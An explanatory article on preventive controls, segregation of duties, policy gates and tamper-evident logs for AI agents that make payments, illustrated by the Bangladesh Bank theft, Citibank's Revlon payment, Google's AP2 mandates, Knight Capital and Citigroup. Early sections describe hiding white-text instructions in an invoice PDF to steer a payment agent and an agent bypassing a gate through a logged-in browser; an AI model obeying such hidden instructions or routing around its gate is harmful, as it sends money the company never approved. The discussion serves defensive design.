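# Preventive controls, segregation of duties and tamper-evident logs for AI systems that can take irreversible actions

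## The four safeguards and why independence matters

Preventive controls, segregation of duties, permission boundaries and tamper-evident logs are safeguards against harm that nobody can undo. Armies, banks and computer engineers developed them over decades, mostly with careless or dishonest people in mind. They now also matter for AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions such as running commands, sending email or making payments. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects within the time and money available. Whether an action is irreversible depends on the circumstances as well as the action itself. For example, deleting a database is irreversible if there is no recent backup.

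### One invoice, four steps

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. Invoices arrive by email as PDF files. The agent reads each one, looks up the matching purchase order and sends money through the company's bank.

This can go wrong in several ways. The model may read $4,200 as $42,000, or pay the same invoice twice. A fraudster may send a convincing invoice with a new account number. A thief may steal the agent's credential (the password, key or token that the bank accepts as proof of permission) and make payments without involving the model. The PDF may also contain instructions aimed at the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes hiding such instructions as white text on a white background. A person can't see the hidden words, but the model receives them with the rest of the page and has no dependable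 way to tell that a stranger wrote them.

Paying an invoice involves four actions. One party proposes a payment of a certain amount to a certain account, a second approves it, a third executes it by sending the order to the bank, and a fourth records what happened. If the agent does all four with one credential, a misread figure reaches the bank unchecked, and the only record of what happened is the agent's own.

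Segregation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no single party can propose, approve, carry out and record it. For the invoices, the model might propose a payment and a clerk approve it. A small program holding the bank credential would then make the payment, and a logging service on another machine would record it. Accountants have long divided work similarly, and banks call their two-person version maker-checker approval.

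### What detection can and cannot do

A preventive control stops a forbidden action before it takes effect. For example, a payment program might refuse any account number that is not on the supplier list. A detective control reveals a forbidden action after it has begun or finished. A bookkeeper who compares the bank statement with the purchase orders each evening is performing one. A corrective control limits or reverses the damage afterwards, such as when a company asks the bank to recall a payment or restores a deleted file from backup.

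A rough formula shows when detection is worth paying for:

loss ≈ r × t

Here r is the rate of harm and t is the time people or machines need to notice and stop it. Suppose the agent starts paying invoices twice, making 30 duplicate payments an hour at $2,000 each. Then r is $60,000 an hour. If an alarm leads someone to stop the agent within 15 minutes, the company loses about $15,000. If nobody notices until the end of an eight-hour day, it loses $480,000, so better monitoring would quickly pay for itself.

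If the agent instead sends one payment of $480,000 to a fraudster, the harm is complete as soon as the money is out of reach, so cutting the detection time t from a day to a second saves nothing. The company can only refuse such payments beforehand, cap their size, or delay them. Delay turns a detective control into a preventive one. If the payment program holds the first payment to any new account for 24 hours, the evening comparison happens while the money is still in the bank, although honest new suppliers also wait a day longer to be paid.

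In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliable detection could replace prevention. In their example, an army that knows the enemy has seen its plan can draw up another, which makes the stolen copy worthless. This works because the army learns of the theft before anyone has acted on the plan. Saltzer and Schroeder added that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can repair the data and erase the traces.

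### A gate outside the model

A permission boundary is a limit on what an agent can do, enforced by software or hardware that the agent cannot change. For example, a bank account can be set to reject payment orders above $10,000. The same limit written in the model's instructions doesn't count as a boundary, because the model may misread it or follow a hidden instruction that contradicts it.

The idea goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The worry was that a legitimate user might write a program to seize control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof,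 to run on every attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it works.

The requirements were hard to meet. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely.

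In the invoice example the counterpart of a reference monitor is a policy gate, a program outside the model that allows, refuses or refers each proposed action according to fixed rules. Bhattarai and Vu set out one design in three steps:

1. The model selects an action from a finite list and fills in its details, such as the supplier, the amount and the invoice number.
2. A checker that contains no language model applies fixed rules to the proposal and its context, including who the user is, and returns "allow" or "deny".
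3. If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter translates the proposal into an actual instruction to the bank's system.

The model never issues the bank instruction itself. A hidden sentence in a PDF can change what the model proposes, but not the rule the checker applies. This guarantee holds only if the checker's code is correct and every route to the bank passes through it. If the agent also has a web browser logged in to the company's bank account, it can bypass the checker.

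Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never give a guarantee of this kind, though they accept that it can make attacks less likely to succeed. If the company can reverse an action, a low success rate may be good enough. For a large payment it probably is not, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. They also say that a gate does not prevent harm through permitted actions. If the rule allows payments of up to $10,000 to listed suppliers, the gate will pass a padded invoice for $9,900 from a listed supplier.

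Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder bear on how to write the rules. Least privilege means giving each party only the access its task needs, so the model can read invoices but has no bank credential. Fail-safe defaults means refusing everything except what a rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this approach because its mistakes are easier to notice. An honest supplier left off a list of permitted accounts complains and the company fixes the list, whereas a payment to a fraudster left off a list of forbidden accounts goes through and may go unnoticed. A related idea is to fail closed, which means refusing an action when the control itself is broken or its result is uncertain.

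### Two keys

The best-known example of segregation of duties is the launch procedure for nuclear missiles. When a crew for the American Minuteman missile receives a launch order, both officers compare its code with a sealed authenticator kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. Each also holds one of two launch keys, and they must turn the keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another control centre must verify the order and turn its own keys before the missiles launch.

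Because the slots are far apart, the rule does not depend on the officers' willingness to follow it. US Air Force policy on critical weapons also requires each of the two people to know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. A clerk who clicks "approve" without looking at the purchase order does not meet that standard, even though the log shows two names.

Saltzer and Schroeder brought the two-key idea into computing as "separation of privilege", and credited R. Needham with making the observation in 1973. They wrote that once different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection. Since programs can hold keys, the principle also applies when a model and a gate share a task.

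David Clark and David Wilson proposed a security model for business in 1987. Military security rules dealt mainly with secrecy, whereas a company cares at least as much about whether its accounts are correct. In their model, people can change protected data only by running certified procedures, each of which must take the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Every procedure adds enough information to a log to reconstruct the operation later. A procedure that takes in untrusted material, such as an emailed invoice, must either turn it into a valid record or reject it. Under these rules, the agent could call a procedure named "schedule payment" but could not write to the ledger, and the engineer who certified that procedure could not use it to pay anyone.

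The modern rule is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access rights to match. The organisation chooses the duties, though the accompanying discussion says that people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. NIST describes the aim as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", acknowledging that two people who conspire can defeat the control. For this reason, it suggests rotating the approvers in dual authorisation, where two people must approve a command. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response.

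The catalogue already applies least privilege to processes that act on a user's behalf, as agents do. NIST is now adapting its controls to AI more directly. Its August 2025 announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, includes single-agent and multi-agent systems among the planned use cases.

### Two meanings of "immutable"

People call a log immutable in two senses. In the first, the log is kept on write-once storage, which prevents anyone from altering or deleting a record for a set period. NIST gives recordable CDs and DVDs as examples. Rewritable discs and USB drives with a write-protect switch do not qualify, because someone can turn the protection off.

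In the other sense, the record reveals changes. A tamper-evident log is a record built so that people can detect later changes or deletions. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data changes. Suppose each entry in the payment log includes the hash of the entry before it. A thief who edits entry 40 to hide a payment changes that entry's hash, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 41. The thief can repair entry 41, but then entry 42 does not match, and so on to the end of the log. An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute every hash. To rule that out, an outsider must hold a recent hash, or the logging service must sign its hashes with a secret key that the intruder lacks. (Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, arranges its hashes in a branching structure called a Merkle tree.)

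A hash reveals that a log entry has changed but cannot restore the original. Write-once storage keeps the original, but outsiders have to trust that nobody has replaced the whole disc.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require American stockbrokers to keep their electronic records in write-once storage, which prevents changes. Since January 2023, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a firm may instead keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. Staff can then modify or delete a record, but the system must log each change, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also keep enough information to recreate the original. A hash alone can't do that, but the audit trail still relies on the system that keeps it.

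Neither kind of log stops a false entry from being written. NIST notes that write-once media protect a record only after it reaches the audit trail. In the invoice example, the payment program should therefore write the entry, because it has the data that was sent to the bank and the model has only its own proposal. NIST also recommends keeping logs on a physically separate system, so that a break-in on one machine does not also compromise the record of the break-in.

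When the log itself fails, NIST allows several responses, from overwriting the oldest records to shutting the system down. For irreversible payments, the cautious rule is that the program sends no money unless it can write the record first, but a full disk can then stop the company from paying anyone.

### When two safeguards fail together

All of this assumes the second party will catch the first party's mistakes. The missile procedure shows how that assumption can fail. Two crews turn four keys, but every officer checks only that the order is authentic. Nobody checks whether the person who gave it is sane. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Four keyholders protect no better than one if the order is authentic but the president is insane. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats multiple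 safeguards at once, so they do not count as independent.

A second formula puts a size on the problem. Let the proposer make an error with probability p. Of those errors, let a share b be ones that the proposer and the checker are both bound to make, for example because both rely on the same falsified supplier record. The checker catches none of these. Of the remaining share, 1 − b, the checker misses a fraction m. The chance that a given invoice ends in harm is then

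p(b + (1 − b)m)

The figures below are an illustration and do not come from measurements. They assume that the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong.

| Arrangement | Chance of harm | Bad payments per 100,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1% | 1,000 |
| Checker misses 5%, no shared errors | 0.05% | 50 |
| Checker misses 5%, 30% of errors shared | 0.335% | 335 |
| Same, but checker misses only 2.5% | 0.318% | 318 |
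| Same, with a second checker added who also misses 5% | 0.302% | 302 |
| One checker who misses 5%, 15% of errors shared | 0.193% | 193 |

Shared errors raise the rate of bad payments almost sevenfold, from 0.05% to 0.335%. A more careful checker then hardly helps, and neither does a second checker that misses the same errors. Halving the shared errors prevents 142 bad payments per 100,000 invoices, while halving the checker's other misses prevents 17.

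Overlap is easy to create by accident. The clerk may approve payments from a summary that the agent wrote, so a figure the agent misread also misleads the clerk. The company may use a second copy of the same model as its checker. Bhattarai and Vu point out that a model set to guard another model has the same weakness if it reads the same mixture of trusted and untrusted text. NIST defines independence strictly for one narrow case, the filters that inspect files passing between security domains. Two filters count as independent only if they use different code and different supporting libraries, and run as separate processes. No equally precise test exists for a clerk and a model, but one can still ask what both depend on. Although a fixed-rule gate can't interpret invoices, it does well by that measure because a sentence that fools the model has no effect on it.

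The formula understates the risk from fraud because it treats b as a fixed share of ordinary mistakes. A fraudster who knows the system will look for cases that both parties get wrong, so the overlap on a given attack may be close to 100%, however low it was in testing. The remedy is to give the checker different evidence. For example, the clerk can telephone the supplier on a number already on file, or compare the invoice with a purchase order in a system that the agent cannot write to.

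The formula also leaves out false denials, the refusals of legitimate actions. If the checker wrongly refuses 1% of the 99,000 correct invoices, it blocks 990 good payments, more than the 950 bad ones it stops even with no shared errors. A late payment usually costs far less than a lost one, so the check may still be worthwhile for large sums, but it may not be for small ones. A company might reasonably let the gate pass small payments on its own and send the clerk only payments above a set amount or to a new account.

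## Bank payments: the Bangladesh Bank theft and Citibank's Revlon error

Banks divide the work of sending money through maker-checker approval. A typical payment takes four steps:

1. The maker enters the payee, the account number and the amount. The payment system stores the order without sending it.
2. The checker logs in separately, compares the stored order with the invoice or contract behind it, and releases or rejects it. Some banks add a third person for large sums and call the result six-eye approval.
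3. The system sends the order to the bank that holds the money. That bank pays and returns a confirmation.
4. Someone who neither entered nor released the order compares the confirmations with the accounts. Accountants call this reconciliation.

When the checker releases a payment, that step is a preventive control. Reconciliation is a detective control, which can catch a payment that the maker and checker both got wrong or that neither of them made. In 2016, thieves got past the staff in all three roles at Bangladesh Bank by taking over the computers they used in common. In 2020, three people at Citibank approved a mistaken payment of about $900 million because they all had the same misunderstanding.

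### Thirty-five orders from Dhaka

Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) and sends payment orders over SWIFT, an international messaging network for banks. On 5 February 2016, thieves used the bank's SWIFT connection to send 35 orders totaling close to $1 billion. In 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking team.

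According to the US criminal complaint, as summarised by IELR Blog (2018), the thieves used the terminals that linked the bank to SWIFT to send fraudulently authenticated messages. Payment software usually distinguishes the maker from the checker by their credentials, so an intruder who controls both people's terminals can capture both sets or change the program that requires them. The duties were still formally separate, but the New York Fed saw only the messages and could not tell whether two people had approved them.

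The same intrusion disabled reconciliation. PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers* quotes the complaint on malware that interfered with the bank's confirmation documents and its database of sent messages. Other malware then deleted the evidence. The bank's printer had also stopped working. When staff restarted it, it printed urgent messages from the New York Fed, according to the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*. Entry, release, confirmation and records all depended on one group of computers, so the overlap in the earlier formula for shared errors was close to 100%.

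The sums came out as follows:

| Stage | Orders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves requested | 35 | about $951 million |
| New York Fed stopped | 30 | about $850 million |
| New York Fed released | 5 | $101 million |
| Other banks stopped on the way to Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million |
| Reached the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |
| Philippines later returned | | about $15 million |
| Still missing in November 2026 | | $66.4 million |

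### The checks outside the bank

Fortune's *Here’s How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016) reported the New York Fed's defense that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders. This was true, but authentication could show only that the orders came through Bangladesh Bank's connection with valid credentials, not that anyone at the bank had decided to pay.

A series of checks on computers that the thieves did not control saved most of the money, although none was designed to detect this kind of theft. The New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because of their formatting. When the thieves sent them again, it paid five and stopped 30. A source quoted by Fortune (2016) said that the Fed could not explain the difference. The formatting check delayed the thieves by a few hours. A policy gate that refuses an agent's badly formed request without alerting anyone has the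 same weakness, because the agent can correct the request and try again.

The New York Fed looked more closely at the 30 orders because the address of the Philippine bank receiving the money contained the word "Jupiter", Das and Spicer reported for Reuters in July 2016. An oil tanker and a shipping company of that name were under US sanctions against Iran. The sanctions filter had produced a false positive, since the payments had nothing to do with Iran. If the thieves had picked a bank branch with a different address, the New York Fed might have paid out more than nine times as much as it did.

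A spelling mistake stopped one more payment, the $20 million for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. The thieves had written "fandation" instead of "foundation". DW's *Typo foils billion-dollar bank heist* says Deutsche Bank, which was routing the money, spotted the error, while the US complaint says the receiving bank did. Early reports credited the typo with saving most of the billion. The later breakdown in Dark Reading (2016) suggests it played a smaller role, since one order failed because of its spelling and 30 went to sanctions review.

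Staff in New York had also noticed the unusual number of requests and asked Bangladesh Bank about them, but their questions went to the disabled printer. When Bangladesh Bank realized what had happened, it sent four emails and a fax asking the New York Fed to stop payment. It sent official stop messages two days later, when its SWIFT system was working again, and the New York Fed replied on 9 February. This sequence comes from American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*, which also reports that the two banks agreed on a "multi-tiered payment authentication system" within a week. A telephone call to a number already on file would have been a simple safeguard, because the thieves' malware could not have intercepted it.

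### Ten years of recovery

The $81 million went to three casinos as Philippine pesos. The Philippine government recovered about $15 million from one casino's owner and returned it, according to a Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026). Including the Sri Lankan payment, Bangladesh has recovered about a third of what the New York Fed released.

Legal action has so far recovered little of the rest. In January 2019 Bangladesh Bank filed suit in New York against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the money. It also sued RCBC managers and owners of companies that allegedly helped launder the money, according to Willkie's *National bank of Bangladesh sues to recover funds stolen by hackers* (2019). RCBC asked the court to dismiss the case. BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025) reported that a court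 in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025. Bangladesh still needs cooperation from the Philippines to collect it.

The criminal case in Bangladesh has also moved slowly. By mid-2026 police had drafted charges against 64 people and institutions, including Atiur Rahman, the central bank's governor at the time of the theft, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *Reserve heist*. On 25 November 2026 the police missed the court's deadline to submit their report for the hundredth time, and the court set a new deadline of 30 December.

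### Six eyes at Citibank

Citibank was the administrative agent for a seven-year, $1.8 billion loan that the cosmetics company Revlon had taken out in 2016, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. In August 2020 it had to pay them some interest as part of a refinancing. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter a full repayment of the loan. The interest would go to the lenders, and staff would redirect the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank.

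Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank by default, according to the law firm Cadwalader's account of the case. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to enter the internal account in three fields on the screen, but they filled in only one. The maker, the checker and the final approver all believed that one was enough, and on 11 August Citibank sent the lenders the entire principal along with the interest.

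Nobody had stolen a credential at Citibank, and all three people looked at the payment before it went out. But they all misunderstood the screen in the same way, so a fourth person with the same misunderstanding would not have caught the error. The software's default made this worse. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle, the software would have kept the money inside the bank unless someone explicitly chose to send it out.

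Citibank noticed the next day and asked for its money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate, but investment managers holding more than $500 million refused. They relied on New York's discharge-for-value doctrine, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed even if the sender paid it by mistake, as long as the creditor did not know about the mistake.

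On 16 February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. He noted that the transfers matched the outstanding principal and interest "to the penny". The accompanying notices also described interest as due, which made sense only if Revlon was repaying the loan early. Because the amounts matched, an automatic check comparing the payment with the loan balance would have found nothing wrong.

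The Second Circuit appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022 in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). According to Mayer Brown (2022), the court's reasons were that Revlon's debt was not yet due and that the transfer was strange enough that the lenders should have suspected an error. The court called letting them keep the money a "huge windfall". Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's docket page for the case.

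A court ruling barred Citibank from taking back the $500 million for almost 19 months. The payment became recoverable again because of a legal argument about when the loan fell due. Citibank could at least pursue known investment firms in a court with jurisdiction over them, while Bangladesh Bank was pursuing cash that had passed through casinos in another country.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

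An agent that makes purchases raises both problems again, since an attacker may control it or it may misunderstand what its user wants. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is designed to limit the damage. It records the user's approval in digitally signed mandates, which tie that approval to a payee, an amount and a time limit.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the following sequence for a user who will be absent when the sale opens:

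1. The agent drafts limits for the purchase and the payment.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the limits to the user and obtains a signature. The result is a pair of open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each contains the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use it.
3. The agent finds tickets, and the seller signs the exact order.
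4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this order. The payment mandate names one payee and one amount, and includes a hash of the order.
5. The credential provider, which holds the user's card details, compares the closed payment mandate with the user's limits. It releases a payment credential only if they match. The seller does the same with the purchase mandate.
6. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

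If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve it directly. Whether or not the user is present, ordinary code must carry out the checks, which makes them a policy gate as defined earlier. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes it as infeasible to prevent hidden instructions from misleading a model, and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

The limits can cover the permitted payees, the size of each payment, the total budget, the number of repeat payments and when they may happen. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows up to $200 for one named shop within one hour, and 13 seconds later the agent signs a payment of $199. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an attacker who steals that payment mandate can't use it for any other order, because the hash does not match and verification fails.

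These protections depend heavily on how developers use them. The payment limits are optional, and *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) found that Google's starting sample for purchases with the user present left them empty. The sample for purchases with the user absent included a list of payees and a price range. The limit on a single payment is a whole number of cents, but the specification gives no unit for the total budget, and its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. A developer who entered both in cents could allow a hundred times the intended total.

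To enforce a budget, someone also has to keep a running total, because an agent can spend the same allowance at several shops while each payment passes its own check. AP2 instructs the agent's software not to sign overlapping payments and allows outside parties to refuse them, but does not require those parties to refuse. This is a weak arrangement for a protocol that treats agents as potential attackers. In 2026, EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for a shared record of what a consumer has authorised. The draft gives cumulative budgets and recurring purchases as cases that may need such a record.

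AP2 is still under development. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced both changes. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue on online payments* (2026) reported that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review and further develop the protocol. Four months later the public documentation still described version 0.2. By then the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping, offered AP2's mandates as an optional extension, active only if both the business and the shopping platform support it.

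### Would mandates have stopped either payment?

AP2 could not have handled either transfer as it stands. It supports card payments, while AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists bank transfers as future work. But a bank could apply the same kinds of limit to its own orders, with these likely results:

| Limit | Bangladesh Bank | Citibank |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted payees | Refuses the thieves' accounts, if they cannot edit the list | Allows the payment, because the lenders were on the loan |
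| Maximum amount | Caps the loss, if it covers the total as well as each order | Refuses the payment, if the cap is the interest due |
| Permitted dates | Little effect, because the thieves wrote new orders | Refuses the principal, if its mandate starts in 2023 |
| Hash of the exact order | No effect, because the thieves wrote the orders | No effect if staff sign the same misleading screen |

Whether a signed mandate would have stopped the Bangladesh Bank theft depends on where the signing key and the trusted screen were kept. If both had been on the compromised terminals, the thieves could have signed a mandate naming their own accounts, and the New York Fed would have received another valid signature. AP2 permits such an arrangement, since one company may play all five of its roles. A safer design would keep the key on a separate device and have the New York Fed hold the list of payees,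 with a waiting period for additions. The delay may be acceptable for a central bank that pays few new recipients.

At Citibank, a screen showing that about $900 million was about to leave the bank might have been enough, because at least one of the three people handling the payment would probably have objected. A cap on the amount could also have worked, but only if someone had calculated the interest separately and signed for that amount before anyone opened the repayment screen. If Flexcube had set the cap from its own payment fields, the cap would have equalled the full repayment and the transfer would have passed.

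## Automated trading: Knight Capital and Citigroup

The three people who approved the Revlon payment had time to look at it, but automated trading software splits each instruction into many small orders and sends them to stock exchanges faster than anyone can read them. Mistakes are also hard to reverse, because a firm that buys shares by accident can usually only sell them again at whatever price the market then offers.

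Trading firms therefore put limits in software and have people watch the results. Knight Capital had limits in 2012, but they could not stop its orders. In 2022, Citigroup's limits in London stopped more than half of a mistaken $444 billion sale, but $1.4 billion of shares still reached the market.

### The market access rule

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers that access. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to do the following before an order reaches the market:

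- Reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
- Reject orders that break legal requirements, including orders from people barred from trading a particular security.
- Keep everyone except approved people and accounts out of the trading system.

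The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer cannot loosen its own limits. The rule requires a policy gate but lets the broker choose the values. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when its systems failed. Its staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that Knight complied. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the staff did not consider what would happen if the order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, malfunctioned.

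### One server in eight

The failure of 1 August 2012 took nine years to assemble:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
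4. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.
5. On 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market for purchases and sales that were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions, roughly 19,000 per order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

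Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute the router ran. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have kept the loss to around $50 million, though the actual loss did not build up steadily. By the earlier loss-rate formula, faster detection would have reduced the loss.

Knight's staff instead tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

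### The 97 emails and the unconnected limits

Knight had received a clue before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent orders for early trading, and from 8:01 an internal system responded with emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened.

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them. Nobody had the job of responding, and the emails had no effect on the router. Even a careful reader would have had to realise that an error about a function abandoned in 2003 meant a server was missing its new code. Knight could have made the error block the router from trading until someone cleared it. This control would have failed closed, but it would have delayed trading on mornings when the error was harmless.

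The SEC found similar gaps at Knight. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router within about a second, though orders already sent could still have been filled.

Senior staff noticed positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened, did not display the limits and generated no automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

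Another control capped the price of each order, but it did not cover orders for the exchange's opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. Most of Knight's other checks ran before orders reached the router, so they were applied to the 212 legitimate orders and missed the error that arose afterwards. The SEC (2013) noted that Knight lacked a control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

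The earlier invoice example could have the same gap. If a bug makes the adapter behind the policy gate send one approved payment to the bank 19,000 times, a gate that checks only proposals will not stop the repeats. The payment program also needs a limit on outgoing payments, such as a daily total enforced by the bank.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the software deployment could have averted the event. It also criticised Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

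### $58 million in the wrong box

Citigroup's London trading arm had more controls than Knight, and several of them worked. Two British regulators investigated its error of 2 May 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) mainly regulates market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) together give an almost minute-by-minute account.

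A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The usual tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. It had one field for the dollar value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. One unit was worth about $7,700, so this created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

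The trader then checked a field that normally showed the total value. The data feed behind it was down, and the software had substituted a price of −1 for the missing index price. The software multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected except for the minus sign. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. One warning should have shown the total value of the sale, but because market data was missing, it showed only that the value could not be found. The missing data had therefore weakened two checks at once, a common-cause failure. The trader could cancel everything or override the warnings, and overrode them. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

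The orders passed to CitiSmart, Citigroup's system for automated trading. News reports and the regulators' own summaries quote several different totals, which belong to different steps:

| Step | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's mistaken entry | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart rejected at entry | 7 | $7 billion |
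| CitiSmart began to trade | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The FCA also reports that $255 billion was blocked, which is the sum of the $248 billion and the $7 billion. Subtracting the suspended orders from $189 billion leaves $26 billion. That is $1.4 billion more than the $24.6 billion figure, and the difference matches the amount sold.

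Much of the protection came from the trader's choice of algorithm, which was not a safety control. The algorithm spreads sales over the day to get an average price, and it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled at 9:10, about 14 minutes after trading began. Even so, a major index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

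### Blocks, warnings, alerts and kill switches

Citigroup's controls differed mainly in what happened if nobody reacted, or if someone reacted wrongly.

| Control | What it does | Result on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Cancels an order, and the trader cannot override it | Stopped $248 billion |
| Soft block, or warning | Holds an order until the trader cancels or overrides | Trader overrode every warning together |
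| Suspension | Pauses an order already trading until staff release it | Paused $163 billion |
| Alert | Tells staff about an order while it continues | Staff did not act on 284 alerts |
| Kill switch | Cancels all orders that have not yet traded | Trader cancelled this basket after several attempts |

The hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately, refusing any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders were within the limits. Citigroup had no hard block in London on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA found that such a block would have cancelled the whole basket.

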